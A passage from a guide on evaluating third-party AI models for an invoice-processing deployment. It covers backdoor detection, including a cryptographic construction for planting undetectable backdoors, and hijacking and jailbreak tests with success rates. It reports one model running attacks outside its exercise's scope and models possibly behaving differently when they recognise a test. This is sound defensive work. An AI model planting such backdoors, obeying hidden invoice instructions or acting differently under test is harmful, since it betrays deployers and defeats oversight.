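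*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly sharp separation in models of 1 and 8 billion weights with a harmless backdoor that switched the output from English to French or German. But the researchers had planted the triggers themselves and knew what to look for.

A probe detects a backdoor when the backdoor fires. Reviewers don't have the trigger before deployment, so if a probe flags none of 300 ordinary invoices, they learn little more than they would from the invoices themselves. The probe is more useful as an alarm after deployment. The company would then have to choose the alarm's threshold, which the AUROC figure doesn't specify. If the alarm went off on 1% of clean invoices, the company would have 200 false alarms a month to investigate.

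### Comparing with a clean reference

If a supplier made its model by fine-tuning a public one, the buyer can compare the two. Comparing their answers only requires sending both models the same inputs, but a backdoor may not change the answers until an input contains its trigger. If the buyer has both sets of weights, it can also compare the models' activations, which may reveal that a text is unusual even if it doesn't set off the backdoor.

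In the Harry Potter experiment, the same paper scored the 512 generated texts using a matched model for comparison, and the one relevant text ranked second. The first and third were meaningless strings of numbers. This ranking would help an investigator with time to read the top of the list, but one case doesn't establish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

Finding a clean reference model is harder. If poisoned web pages got into the public model's original training data, the fine-tuned model may have inherited a backdoor, and comparing the two might not reveal it. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes a model in many ways, so most differences will be harmless.

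### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better scanners can't detect all hidden behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proved that an attacker can plant backdoors that no practical test will find, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Their example is a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell applicants a secret way to get approved, by changing a few insignificant digits in their applications. It can do this with a digital signature, the same tool that publishers use to sign files:

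1. The company creates a private key and builds the matching signature check into the model.
2. If an application doesn't contain a valid signature, the model gives its normal answer.
3. If the altered digits form a valid signature, the model gives the answer the company wants.

Testers who can only send inputs to the model will not find the backdoor, even if they can compare the model with a copy that has no backdoor. They would have to forge a signature to find a single application on which the two models disagree. Seeing some doctored applications wouldn't help them create a new one either. This construction works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories).

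Testers who have the weights can look for the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues devised a different method to evade them. The dishonest company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. To tell the tampered model from an honest one, testers would have to solve a problem that cryptographers consider intractable.

The proof that backdoors can be undetectable even to testers who can inspect the weights covers only two simple kinds of model, one built on random features and one with a single hidden layer. Language models have many layers and produce text instead of categories. Goldwasser and colleagues' conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is therefore broader than their proof for these testers. The proof also assumes that the underlying problems are hard to solve, although much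 of modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions. Even if undetectable backdoors can exist, others can be found. Microsoft's scanner found 41 of the 47 backdoors in its tests.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that attackers cannot achieve this kind of secrecy if they work only through the labels of poisoned data, which mark the inputs that should trigger the behaviour. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs during training. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

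Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, with triggers made of 16 numbers. When the secret rule depended on one of the numbers, the attacker's model recognised triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and a defender who trained on labelled examples reached 85–93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret multipliers, both were about 50% accurate, no better than chance.

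The result is recent, comes from a single author, and concerns reconstructing a trigger rule from examples. A buyer reviewing a new model usually has no examples, so the argument is more useful after an incident, when investigators have collected inputs that set off the backdoor. The result also doesn't cover attackers who change the weights directly. Kaneko cites work that built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models.

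For the invoice company, this makes the supplier's identity and procedures more important. An outsider who plants pages on the web has to leave a pattern that the model can learn, which a scanner has some chance of finding. A malicious supplier can edit the weights directly and could, in principle, hide a backdoor that the company will never find.

### Fine-tuning and pruning as remedies

A buyer with the weights could try to remove a backdoor without finding it, by training the model further on clean data. The evidence that this works is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that further training slowly weakened a backdoor that made models switch language at a trigger. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, three stages of clean training barely affected the stronger trigger, which worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage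 and 92.7% after the last.

Safety training doesn't reliably help either. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training on deliberately difficult inputs made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a newer method, which applies such training to the model's activations, removed backdoors more effectively, although only in the models its developers tested. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can build the signature backdoor to withstand further training.

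Pruning tries to remove the parts of the network that carry the backdoor, but those parts are hard to identify. *LLM Forensics* found that internal features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour that follows. Removing some other features did suppress the triggered language switch, but the researchers found them by comparing triggered prompts with clean ones, which a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

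A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether either remedy worked, because the model behaves normally before and after treatment. Even if the buyer knows a trigger and confirms that it no longer works, variants of it may still work. Both remedies also change the weights, so the buyer has to repeat its tests of ordinary performance.

If a scan finds a working trigger, the invoice company should refuse the model. Somebody may have planted the trigger, and there may be others that the scan missed. If the scan finds nothing, the company can deploy the model, but it should keep comparing every amount with the original order.

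## Testing how the model behaves under attack

Once the files are safe to load, the reviewers can run the model and attack it as an outsider would. The invoice company has so far assumed that its model obeys one hidden instruction in ten, and these tests can measure the actual rate.

### Five failures to test for

The most important test for the invoice company is whether the model obeys instructions hidden in documents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, calls this agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the usual test, in which an agent working on a legitimate task encounters data containing a malicious instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The invoice company would hide a new account number in a trial invoice and check which account number appears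 in the prepared payment.

To test whether a model discloses confidential data, the testers must be able to recognise a leak. The company can fill a test database with invented suppliers and prices that occur nowhere else, such as $731.19, then search everything the model writes for them. An exact search would miss a paraphrase such as "a little over seven hundred dollars", so someone should also read a sample of the output.

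To test for misuse of tools, the company records every action the model attempts, including those that the enforcement point blocks. A blocked attempt does no damage, but it shows what the model would do with wider permissions. Some models misuse tools even when nobody is attacking them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in a simulated security exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so an ordinary customer would not see these rates.

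Compliance with harmful requests is a different problem because the request comes from the user, who may try a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets round a model's refusals. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 complied with 0.33% of harmful requests without a jailbreak and 9.6% with one. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 11.67% and 45.33%. Results for one model would therefore badly mislead a buyer who installed the other. Only a few clerks can type requests to the invoice company's model, so this test matters much less there than it would for a public chatbot.

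If the model writes code, reviewers should also test whether the code is secure. Most models in *aiXamine* (2026) did well on one common test of secure coding but much worse on a harder one, especially when they had to complete code that was already partly insecure. Programmers often ask a model to extend old code, so a buyer should include its own flawed code in the test. Adding a security policy to the instructions moderately improved all the models' results.

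Reviewers should report a separate result for each kind of harm. CAISI tested five malicious tasks, from sending a stranger an innocuous email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but both the success rate and the potential damage varied widely between tasks. A model that often sends the harmless email and rarely steals files could have the same average as one that does the reverse. The invoice company should therefore count diverted payments and leaked prices separately.

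### The model alone and the whole application

A tester can paste invoices into the model and read its answers, or send them through the complete application. Testing the model alone is cheaper, and the company can do it before it has built anything, which makes it a good way to compare candidates. But some failures only appear once the parts are connected:

| Part of the application | Failure that a test of the model alone would miss |
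|---|---|
| Conversion software | It extracts white text that a tester would not have copied from the page |
| Supplier database | A query returns competitors' prices along with the sender's own |
| Payment message | The model's text leaves the company without anyone reading it |
| Error handling | The software resubmits a failed invoice and so gives the attacker another attempt |
| Clerk | The prepared payment looks so tidy that the clerk stops checking the invoice |

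The last row requires a test with people. The threat model includes the assumption that the clerk catches nine in ten wrong accounts and amounts. The company can check this by mixing some wrong payments into an ordinary day's work, with the bank connection switched off.

The application can also be safer than the model. If software takes every account number from the supplier database, the money still goes to the right place even if the model obeys a hidden instruction. The reviewers should record both that the model obeyed and that the payment was correct. Otherwise, someone may later remove the database lookup because the application has never failed a test.

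A supplier's test results come from a different application than the deployer's, and the details of the application affect the scores. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that suppliers' own scores were sometimes higher than independent ones. The evaluators attributed the differences to factors such as the available tools, limits on output length, and chance.

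### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The comparison used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), including some that were public and others that CAISI had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

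NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times as likely as the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

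A buyer needs to know how often an attack works, which a ratio of 12 doesn't show. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that, on one task, R1 tried to send two-factor login codes to an attacker in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models. At those rates, the invoice company's model would obey 37 of its 100 hostile invoices each month if it behaved like R1, or four if it behaved like the US models, and even four would be too many without a clerk or a database check.

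CAISI's newest evaluation with hijacking tests covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a private benchmark in which the model works as an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The evaluation had two parts:

1. CAISI collected 31 public attacks and used them to make the agent perform four malicious tasks, through an email, a calendar entry or a document. For each model and each combination of task and route, it chose the most successful attack on one set of scenarios, then measured that attack on another set.
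2. An automated system developed new attacks for each model and tried them one after another. This part covered one malicious task and one route, with five separate runs.

None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. It also appeared to withstand more rounds of the tailored attacks than the other open-weight models in the test, but fewer than the closed US models. CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

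The results for harmful requests were mixed. CAISI asked the model 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and it refused most of them. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits, which weren't framed as overtly malicious. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did. The good hijacking result therefore doesn't show that the model is cautious in general.

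CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without additional filters, as a buyer hosting the model would by default. For these security tests, it ran the US models with their suppliers' filters on, as the public gets them. This comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between the two setups, but it doesn't separate the quality of the models from the effect of the filters, and a buyer could add filters to GLM-5.2. CAISI used a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai appears to serve that version itself. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores to rule out errors in its setup. A buyer can check its own setup the same way before blaming a model for poor results.

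### Criticism of the DeepSeek evaluation

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the 2025 report "a political hit piece disguised as science". He makes models with fewer built-in refusals, so he has a stake in the argument, but several of his points are about method.

Hartford objects that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, such as Llama or Mistral, and so presented a weakness of open models in general as a weakness of DeepSeek. This is partly wrong, since the comparison included gpt-oss, which is an open-weight model. But NIST's summary gives no separate security results for gpt-oss, so it doesn't show whether the weakness is specific to DeepSeek.

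Later evidence partly supports him. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, runs a tracker that measures how often prompt injection succeeds against models within 15 attacks. The rates range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from the American company Nvidia, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones, so knowing a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for testing it.

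Hartford also complains that nobody can reproduce results from private benchmarks. He is right that outsiders have to trust CAISI's results, but suppliers can train a model to pass a public test. The accompanying politics made the results harder to trust. In NIST's announcement, the US Commerce Secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", a much broader claim than a hijacking rate can support.

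CAISI does not seem to have answered Hartford directly. However, its GLM-5.2 assessment compares the model with other Chinese open-weight models and describes the tests in some detail, though they remain private.

Hartford's strongest claim is that downloaded weights send nothing to China, because they only do arithmetic on the user's own machine. That is true of weights in a safe format, and NIST's summary doesn't allege spyware. But CAISI ran the weights locally, as Ticong notes, and agents using them were still hijacked. If an agent can send email, a hijacker can make it email confidential data to an attacker wherever its weights are stored. Hartford himself advises developers to test any model for vulnerabilities and add safeguards in the application, and the invoice company would do well to do both.

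### How many attacks are enough

Suppose the invoice company sends 300 trial invoices with hidden instructions through its application, and the model obeys none of them. As with the insurer's 300 letters, the true rate could still be close to 1%. The same calculation works for any number of independent trials. If the rate is p, the chance of no successes in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

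(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3 ÷ n.

A bound of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a single success. With 100 hostile invoices a month, the bounds translate as follows:

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound | Obeyed instructions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About ten a month |
| 300 | 1% | One a month |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One in ten months |
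| 30,000 | 0.01% | One in 100 months, or about eight years |

The last column gives long-run averages, so a bad month could exceed them. The 95% confidence level doesn't mean the model has a 95% chance of being this good. The true rate may be far below the bound, but only more trials can show that.

At a success rate of 1%, the 100 hostile invoices would cause an average of 0.8 diverted payments and 0.2 price leaks a month before the clerk's check. If the clerk still catches nine in ten diversions and each remaining success costs $5,000, the expected monthly loss is $1,400, with $400 from diversions and $1,000 from leaks. The threat model assumed a rate of one in ten, which gave $14,000, so the company would have good reason to lower its estimate.

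If one of the 300 attacks succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate rises only to about 1.6%. That figure understates the problem, because an attacker who finds the successful wording can reuse it. If 30 succeed, the true rate is probably between 7% and 14%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a 10% rate from a 5% rate, the difference that changed the company's ranking of threats.

One machine could run 30,000 trials in three and a half days at ten seconds each. Making the trials independent is harder. Suppose the testers write 30 hidden instructions and put each into ten different invoices, for 300 trials. A model that ignores an instruction in one invoice will probably ignore it in the other nine. In the worst case, the 300 trials are only as informative as 30, and the bound is 9.5%. To get a bound of 1%, the testers need about 300 attacks that differ in more than the invoice.

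Repeating the same attack is still useful, because a model can give different answers to identical input. When CAISI tried each of its five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A fraudster who submitted 50 invoices, each with an independent 1% chance of success, would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. The company should therefore also test repeated attempts, unless its software limits how many invoices one sender can submit.

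### Attackers who adapt

The upper bound applies only to attacks like those in the sample. If the company took its 300 attacks from public collections, a clean result shows that public attacks rarely work on its application. The bound does not cover new kinds of attack that an attacker might invent.

Attacks developed for a specific model can succeed far more often than known attacks, as CAISI and UK AISI showed in experiments that CAISI published in January 2025. They tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known hijacking attacks better than most models of its time. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Testers then developed new attacks against this model on some of the office tasks and measured them on the others, where the strongest succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging applications, although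 they weren't designed for them. The model is now old, so these figures are a poor guide to current rates, but the increase shows why a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence that a model is secure.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest, hosted by Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They hijacked every model at least once, but some far more often than others. The more capable models were not always more secure.

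Even a few adapted attacks can account for most of the successful attacks on the invoice company. Suppose 95 of its 100 hostile invoices a month use known attacks that succeed 1% of the time, and five use adapted attacks that succeed 80% of the time. The model would follow about five hostile instructions a month, four of them from adapted attacks. That is about five times as many as the company expected, even though its upper bound for the known attacks was correct.

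The company should therefore also give skilled testers access to the application and let them revise their attacks after each result. The number of attempts before the first success is then more informative than the success rate, because it shows roughly how much effort an attacker would need. The testers must keep some attacks hidden from the developers until the final test, or that test will only show that the developers have fixed the attacks they knew about.

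A small buyer that can't hire such testers can reuse attacks developed by others. After the contest, researchers tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A small buyer will therefore learn more from attacks that have worked on robust models than from a longer list of attacks that have worked on weak ones. However, no such list will contain the rare trigger that activates a planted backdoor.

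### What can make a test misleading

Public test questions spread across the internet, so a model may have seen the answers in training and score better than its ability warrants. CAISI therefore also uses private tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On CAISI's private test, which asks models to rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. The wider gap is consistent with GLM-5.2 having seen more of the public test, but it doesn't prove this, because the two tests demand different skills.

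An agent with internet access can also look up the answers during a test, which is one reason to take the test machine offline. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a public hacking challenge by looking up a solution online.

In security tests, the equivalent problem is a model that has learned to resist well-known attacks and little else. Private tests help, but an evaluator of a proprietary model must either show its questions to the supplier or persuade the supplier to hand over the weights. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a method that uses secure hardware to avoid both. The researchers tested it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite but have not yet extended it to models that run on many machines. A simpler solution for the invoice company is to write its own attacks, put them into its past invoices and not publish them.

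Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. UK AISI acknowledged this limitation for its GPT-6 Astra results, and a Chinese evaluator reported it for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

Thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so evaluators often have another AI model grade them, and that grader makes mistakes. In one experiment in *Context Over Content* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 graded 150 answers in which a jailbreak had worked, and flagged 130 as unsafe. When the researchers added context about deployment, it flagged 122. On a second set of 150, it flagged 112 with or without that context. If the answers were labeled correctly, the grader's ordinary misses were a bigger problem than its sensitivity to context.

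Such misses weaken the zero-failure calculation. If a grader detects only three in four successful attacks and misses the rest at random, finding none in 300 trials supports an upper bound of about 1.3% on the attack success rate, instead of 1%. If it always misses the same subtle kind, such as a price worked into a polite sentence, the test gives no bound for that kind.

Graders can also exaggerate a danger. A model may appear to comply with a harmful request but provide nothing useful, so CAISI also measured how many relevant details each answer contained. The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

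For its most important test, the invoice company can use an ordinary program instead of an AI grader. The program can compare the account number in each prepared payment with the one in the supplier database, and it will return the same result each time it checks the same data. To find leaked prices, the company can use both an exact search and an AI grader, and have someone read every message that either one flags and a random sample of the rest.

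## Hosted models: what can be checked without the weights

If the invoice company uses a hosted model instead of buying servers, it loses every check that requires the model's files. It can still run the attacks in the previous section, because they need only inputs and outputs.

| Check the buyer loses | What can replace it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning files for harmful code | The host's account of its own scans | Whether the host's servers are clean |
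| Verifying a signature and hashes | Statistical comparison of outputs, or attestation by a secure processor | Small differences, and hosts that cheat |
| Reading the chat template and configuration | The host's documentation, and tests through the host's address | Instructions and filters that the host adds |
| Scanning weights for backdoors, or recording activations | A supplier's or auditor's report | Whether anyone looked for the right behaviour |
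| Keeping the reviewed files in locked storage | A contract that fixes the version, and regular tests for change | Changes between tests |

A hosted model doesn't load on the company's own machines, so harmful code in the model's folder can't steal passwords there. But the host receives the invoices and prices, and a break-in at the host could expose them.

If the model is open-weight, the company can check the public release, but it also has to find out whether the host serves those same weights. If the model is closed, the company has no files to check.

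### Grading the evidence

The buyer's own tests, independent audits, supplier reports and contractual promises can fill the gaps. For questions about behaviour, they are listed roughly from strongest to weakest. The company runs its trial invoices through the service it would actually use, and it knows the right answers. An independent auditor may have better access but tests for a general purpose, and the supplier often pays the fee. The supplier knows most about the model but chooses what to publish. A contractual promise doesn't show how the model behaves today, though it makes a false statement more expensive for the supplier.

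Which check is most useful depends on the question. If the company wants to know whether the host deletes invoices after 30 days, testing the model's answers won't help. An auditor can find out, at least for a sample, by comparing the host's storage with its deletion records. Without an audit, the company has to rely on the host's statement, and a contract gives it a legal claim if that statement is false.

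A system card is a supplier's published account of a model's tests and risks. It establishes only what the supplier claims to have tested and found. Bad results deserve more belief than good ones, since a supplier has little reason to invent a weakness. Before relying on a card, the company should check that the card describes the version it would be using and find out under what conditions the supplier tested that version. Suppose a card reports that 2% of prompt injections succeeded with the supplier's input filter on. That figure doesn't apply if the company would call the model without the filter.

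General security certificates and audit reports describe an organisation rather than the model it hosts. ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard, covers how a company manages information security. A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion on a service company's controls, such as who can log in to its servers. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date. A Type 2 report is more useful because it also covers whether they worked over a period. The buyer should check that the stated scope includes the model service and read any exceptions the auditor noted. Neither document requires testing the model with hostile input, such as a malicious invoice, and a host could hold both while serving the wrong model.

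### Whether an address serves the model it names

Asking a model its name is almost no help in identifying it. Models repeat names from their training data, and a host can put any name in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message.

The risk is greatest with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigated "shadow APIs", which claim to offer official models such as GPT-5 without regional restrictions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) summarizes the results: about 45.8% of the fingerprint checks failed, and one address sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. An established cloud host has more to lose from outright fraud, but it may still compress a model to save money or set it up incorrectly.

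*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the question as a standard statistical problem. The buyer collects answers from a trusted reference and from the host, then tests whether the same model could have produced both. For an open-weight model, the reference can be the original weights run on a rented machine. For a closed model, it can be the supplier's official endpoint if the buyer uses a reseller, or earlier answers from the endpoint being tested. In the last case, the test can reveal a change but can't show that the model was the right one to begin with.

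Comparing single answers doesn't work, because models choose their words partly at random. Suppose the company asks both sources to continue "The invoice was" and keeps three words of each answer:

| Reference | Host |
|---|---|
| paid in full | paid on time |
| paid in June | paid on time |
| sent in June | paid on Friday |

The test counts the positions at which two answers match. "Paid in full" and "paid in June" match in two. On average, pairs within the reference column match in 1.67 positions and pairs within the host's column in 2.33, but pairs across the columns match in only 0.67. The distance between the columns is the sum of the two averages within them, minus twice the average across them:

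1.67 + 2.33 − 2 × 0.67 ≈ 2.67

If one model had written both columns, answers would match about as often across columns as within them, and the distance would be near zero. To test whether chance could explain a distance of 2.67, a program splits the six answers into two groups of three in every possible way and recalculates the distance each time. The original split has the largest distance of the ten, but chance alone would produce that result one time in ten. Six answers are therefore too few to settle the matter, however different the columns look.

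Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. Its power was much lower for the mildest compression, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test always detected a swap to an unrelated model, but detected swaps between some Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

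If a buyer tested 100 hosts and ten served altered models, a test with 77% power and a 5% false alarm rate would catch about eight of the ten and wrongly flag four or five honest hosts. The buyer should therefore repeat the test before accusing any host.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 addresses at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models, using a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than $1. One version of Llama-3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that could alter the answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose addresses passed every test. The paper discloses this and says Together did not see the results before publication. The results are two years old, so they are no guide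 to which host to choose now.

### Hosts that swap only some requests

A host could save money less conspicuously by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin's IRIS tests for this by requesting random digits or strings. These requests have no correct answer, and each model produces some answers more often than others, in a pattern of its own. A program trained on labelled examples learns which answers are untypical of the advertised model.

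Suppose the host diverts 10% of requests to a substitute model, and half of the substitute's answers are recognisable. Each query then has a 5% chance of exposing the host. By the same calculation as for the 300 trial invoices, 59 queries would give a 95% chance of exposing it, provided that the advertised model never gives a suspicious answer itself. When the two models are very similar, the advertised model will often give suspicious answers, and halving the diverted share can then quadruple the number of queries needed.

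Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested 17 models through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts. For pairs of models that were different enough to tell apart, they needed a median of roughly 64 queries to detect that 5% of requests were diverted from one model to the other, 32 for 10%, 16 for 20% and 8 for 40%. A stricter test with 80 queries and a false-alarm rate of 1.7% detected a 30% diversion 85% of the time. That figure excludes 54 of the 272 pairs, many of them close relatives. This limits the test's usefulness, because a smaller model from the same family is an obvious substitute. The researchers made the diverted streams by mixing real answers, so the results don't show how often hosts divert requests.

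If the hosted model acts as an agent, its choice of tools may matter more than its wording. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often two models pick each tool for the same request. If the reference model looks up a supplier in the database 70% of the time and searches the web 30%, while the suspect model does each half the time, the squared distance between their tool frequencies is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. With enough samples, this test can detect any difference in these frequencies, but it misses changes that affect only the text.

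### Detecting silent change

A buyer who wants to monitor an address continuously needs a cheaper test. Before choosing a token, a model gives each possible token a probability, and some hosts return the highest of these. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply and compares the average probabilities over time. In the laboratory, this could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. But only 23% of the reachable addresses on OpenRouter returned probabilities.

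The researchers monitored 189 addresses at ten hosts for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per address per year of monitoring. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which a buyer might expect to stay the same because their weights are published. The researchers couldn't confirm what had happened. Two hosts said they could not share details, and two others did not answer.

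*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes to a model without token probabilities. With randomness set to its minimum, a model normally gives the same first token every time it receives the same input. For a few inputs, two tokens are almost tied and the answer switches between them. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model always gives the same token.

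Repeating one such input three times isn't enough, because an unchanged model with a true tie would give three identical answers a quarter of the time. The researchers used five inputs. If the ties are independent, an unchanged model would give three identical answers on all five only about once in 1,000 checks. They found a suitable input on at most 78% of 131 addresses, so the method doesn't work everywhere.

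Over 23 days, eight of 53 addresses showed lasting changes. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one. A program that requested the old name would have received the new model, though a buyer who read the notices would have known.

### Innocent causes, and harmful ones that look innocent

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the last digits. That order may depend on the processor, the software and how many other customers' requests the machine is handling at once. The same weights and prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities, and occasionally different words.

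Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared hosts serving the same open-weight model and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to compression and low-level calculation software, not to swapped models. A sufficiently sensitive test will flag almost any host, so a positive result needs a second test of whether the difference matters. In the 2024 audit, larger distances correlated only moderately with larger differences in coding accuracy, so the invoice company would do better to rerun its past invoices and count the misread amounts.

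Unintended changes to a hosted model can still do harm. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recount that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

Frequent tests also need a high threshold for reporting a change. Hourly monitoring means 8,760 tests a year, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The company could use a cheap test with a strict threshold to decide when to run an expensive one.

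### Hosts that try to deceive the tests

A host that recognises test prompts can send them to the real model. It could also train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, as Zhang, Zhang and Qin note other researchers have done. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable", because tests on text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions, and numerical noise defeats tests on probabilities. The claim about noise now looks too strong, since later experiments overcame the noise by averaging repeated requests. But those experiments tested for changes that nobody was trying to hide, so the objection still applies to a host determined to cheat. The company can make cheating harder by hiding its test questions inside ordinary invoices.

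A cooperative host can offer a stricter check that uses the seed, the number that determines the random choices in an answer. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the answer is nearly fixed if the buyer runs the same weights with the same seed, so the host has far less room to cheat than under a statistical test. This check works only for open-weight models because the buyer needs the weights. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer would require less trust, but they take several minutes to generate for a model with 13 billion weights, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues.

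### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, a secure processor certifies what it runs. The manufacturer gives the processor a private key that is hard to extract. A check on a hosted model could then go as follows:

1. The buyer sends a new random number, so the host can't reuse an old certificate.
2. The processor hashes the software it has started, and that software hashes the weights as it loads them.
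3. The processor signs the hashes and the random number.
4. The buyer verifies the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the expected ones.
5. The buyer encrypts its requests so that only the certified software can read them.

This gives the buyer of a hosted model something close to the signed manifest it would have for downloaded files. The buyer can calculate the expected hash of an open-weight model's weights, but the supplier of a closed model has to publish it. A match with the supplier's hash proves no more about the model's behaviour than a valid signature does.

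The certificate covers only what runs inside the protected part of the machine. A host could put a filter or an extra instruction in front of that part, unless the encrypted connection ends inside it and the certified software includes every later step. The buyer must also trust the processor's manufacturer, and secure processors have had flaws, some of which can be exploited only with physical access to the machine, which the host has.

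To offer attestation, the host needs suitable processors and new reference hashes after each software update, and it has to accept some loss of speed. If a large model runs on many processors, the host also needs a certificate for each one and has to protect the links between them. The buyer can't add attestation from outside, so in practice it can only choose a host that offers it.

### Contract terms

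The contract should cover what the tests can't, and oblige the host to announce what the tests might catch late.

| Term | What the invoice company should settle |
|---|---|
| Data retention and training | How long the host keeps invoices, answers, logs and backups, and whether it trains models on them |
| Location | The countries where the host stores the data and where it processes them, which may differ |
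| Subcontractors | Who else receives the data, under what duties, and how much notice the company gets of a new one |
| Incident notice | The deadline for reporting a break-in, and whether it runs from suspicion or from confirmation |
| Change notice | Advance warning of changes to weights, compression, system prompt, filters or serving software |
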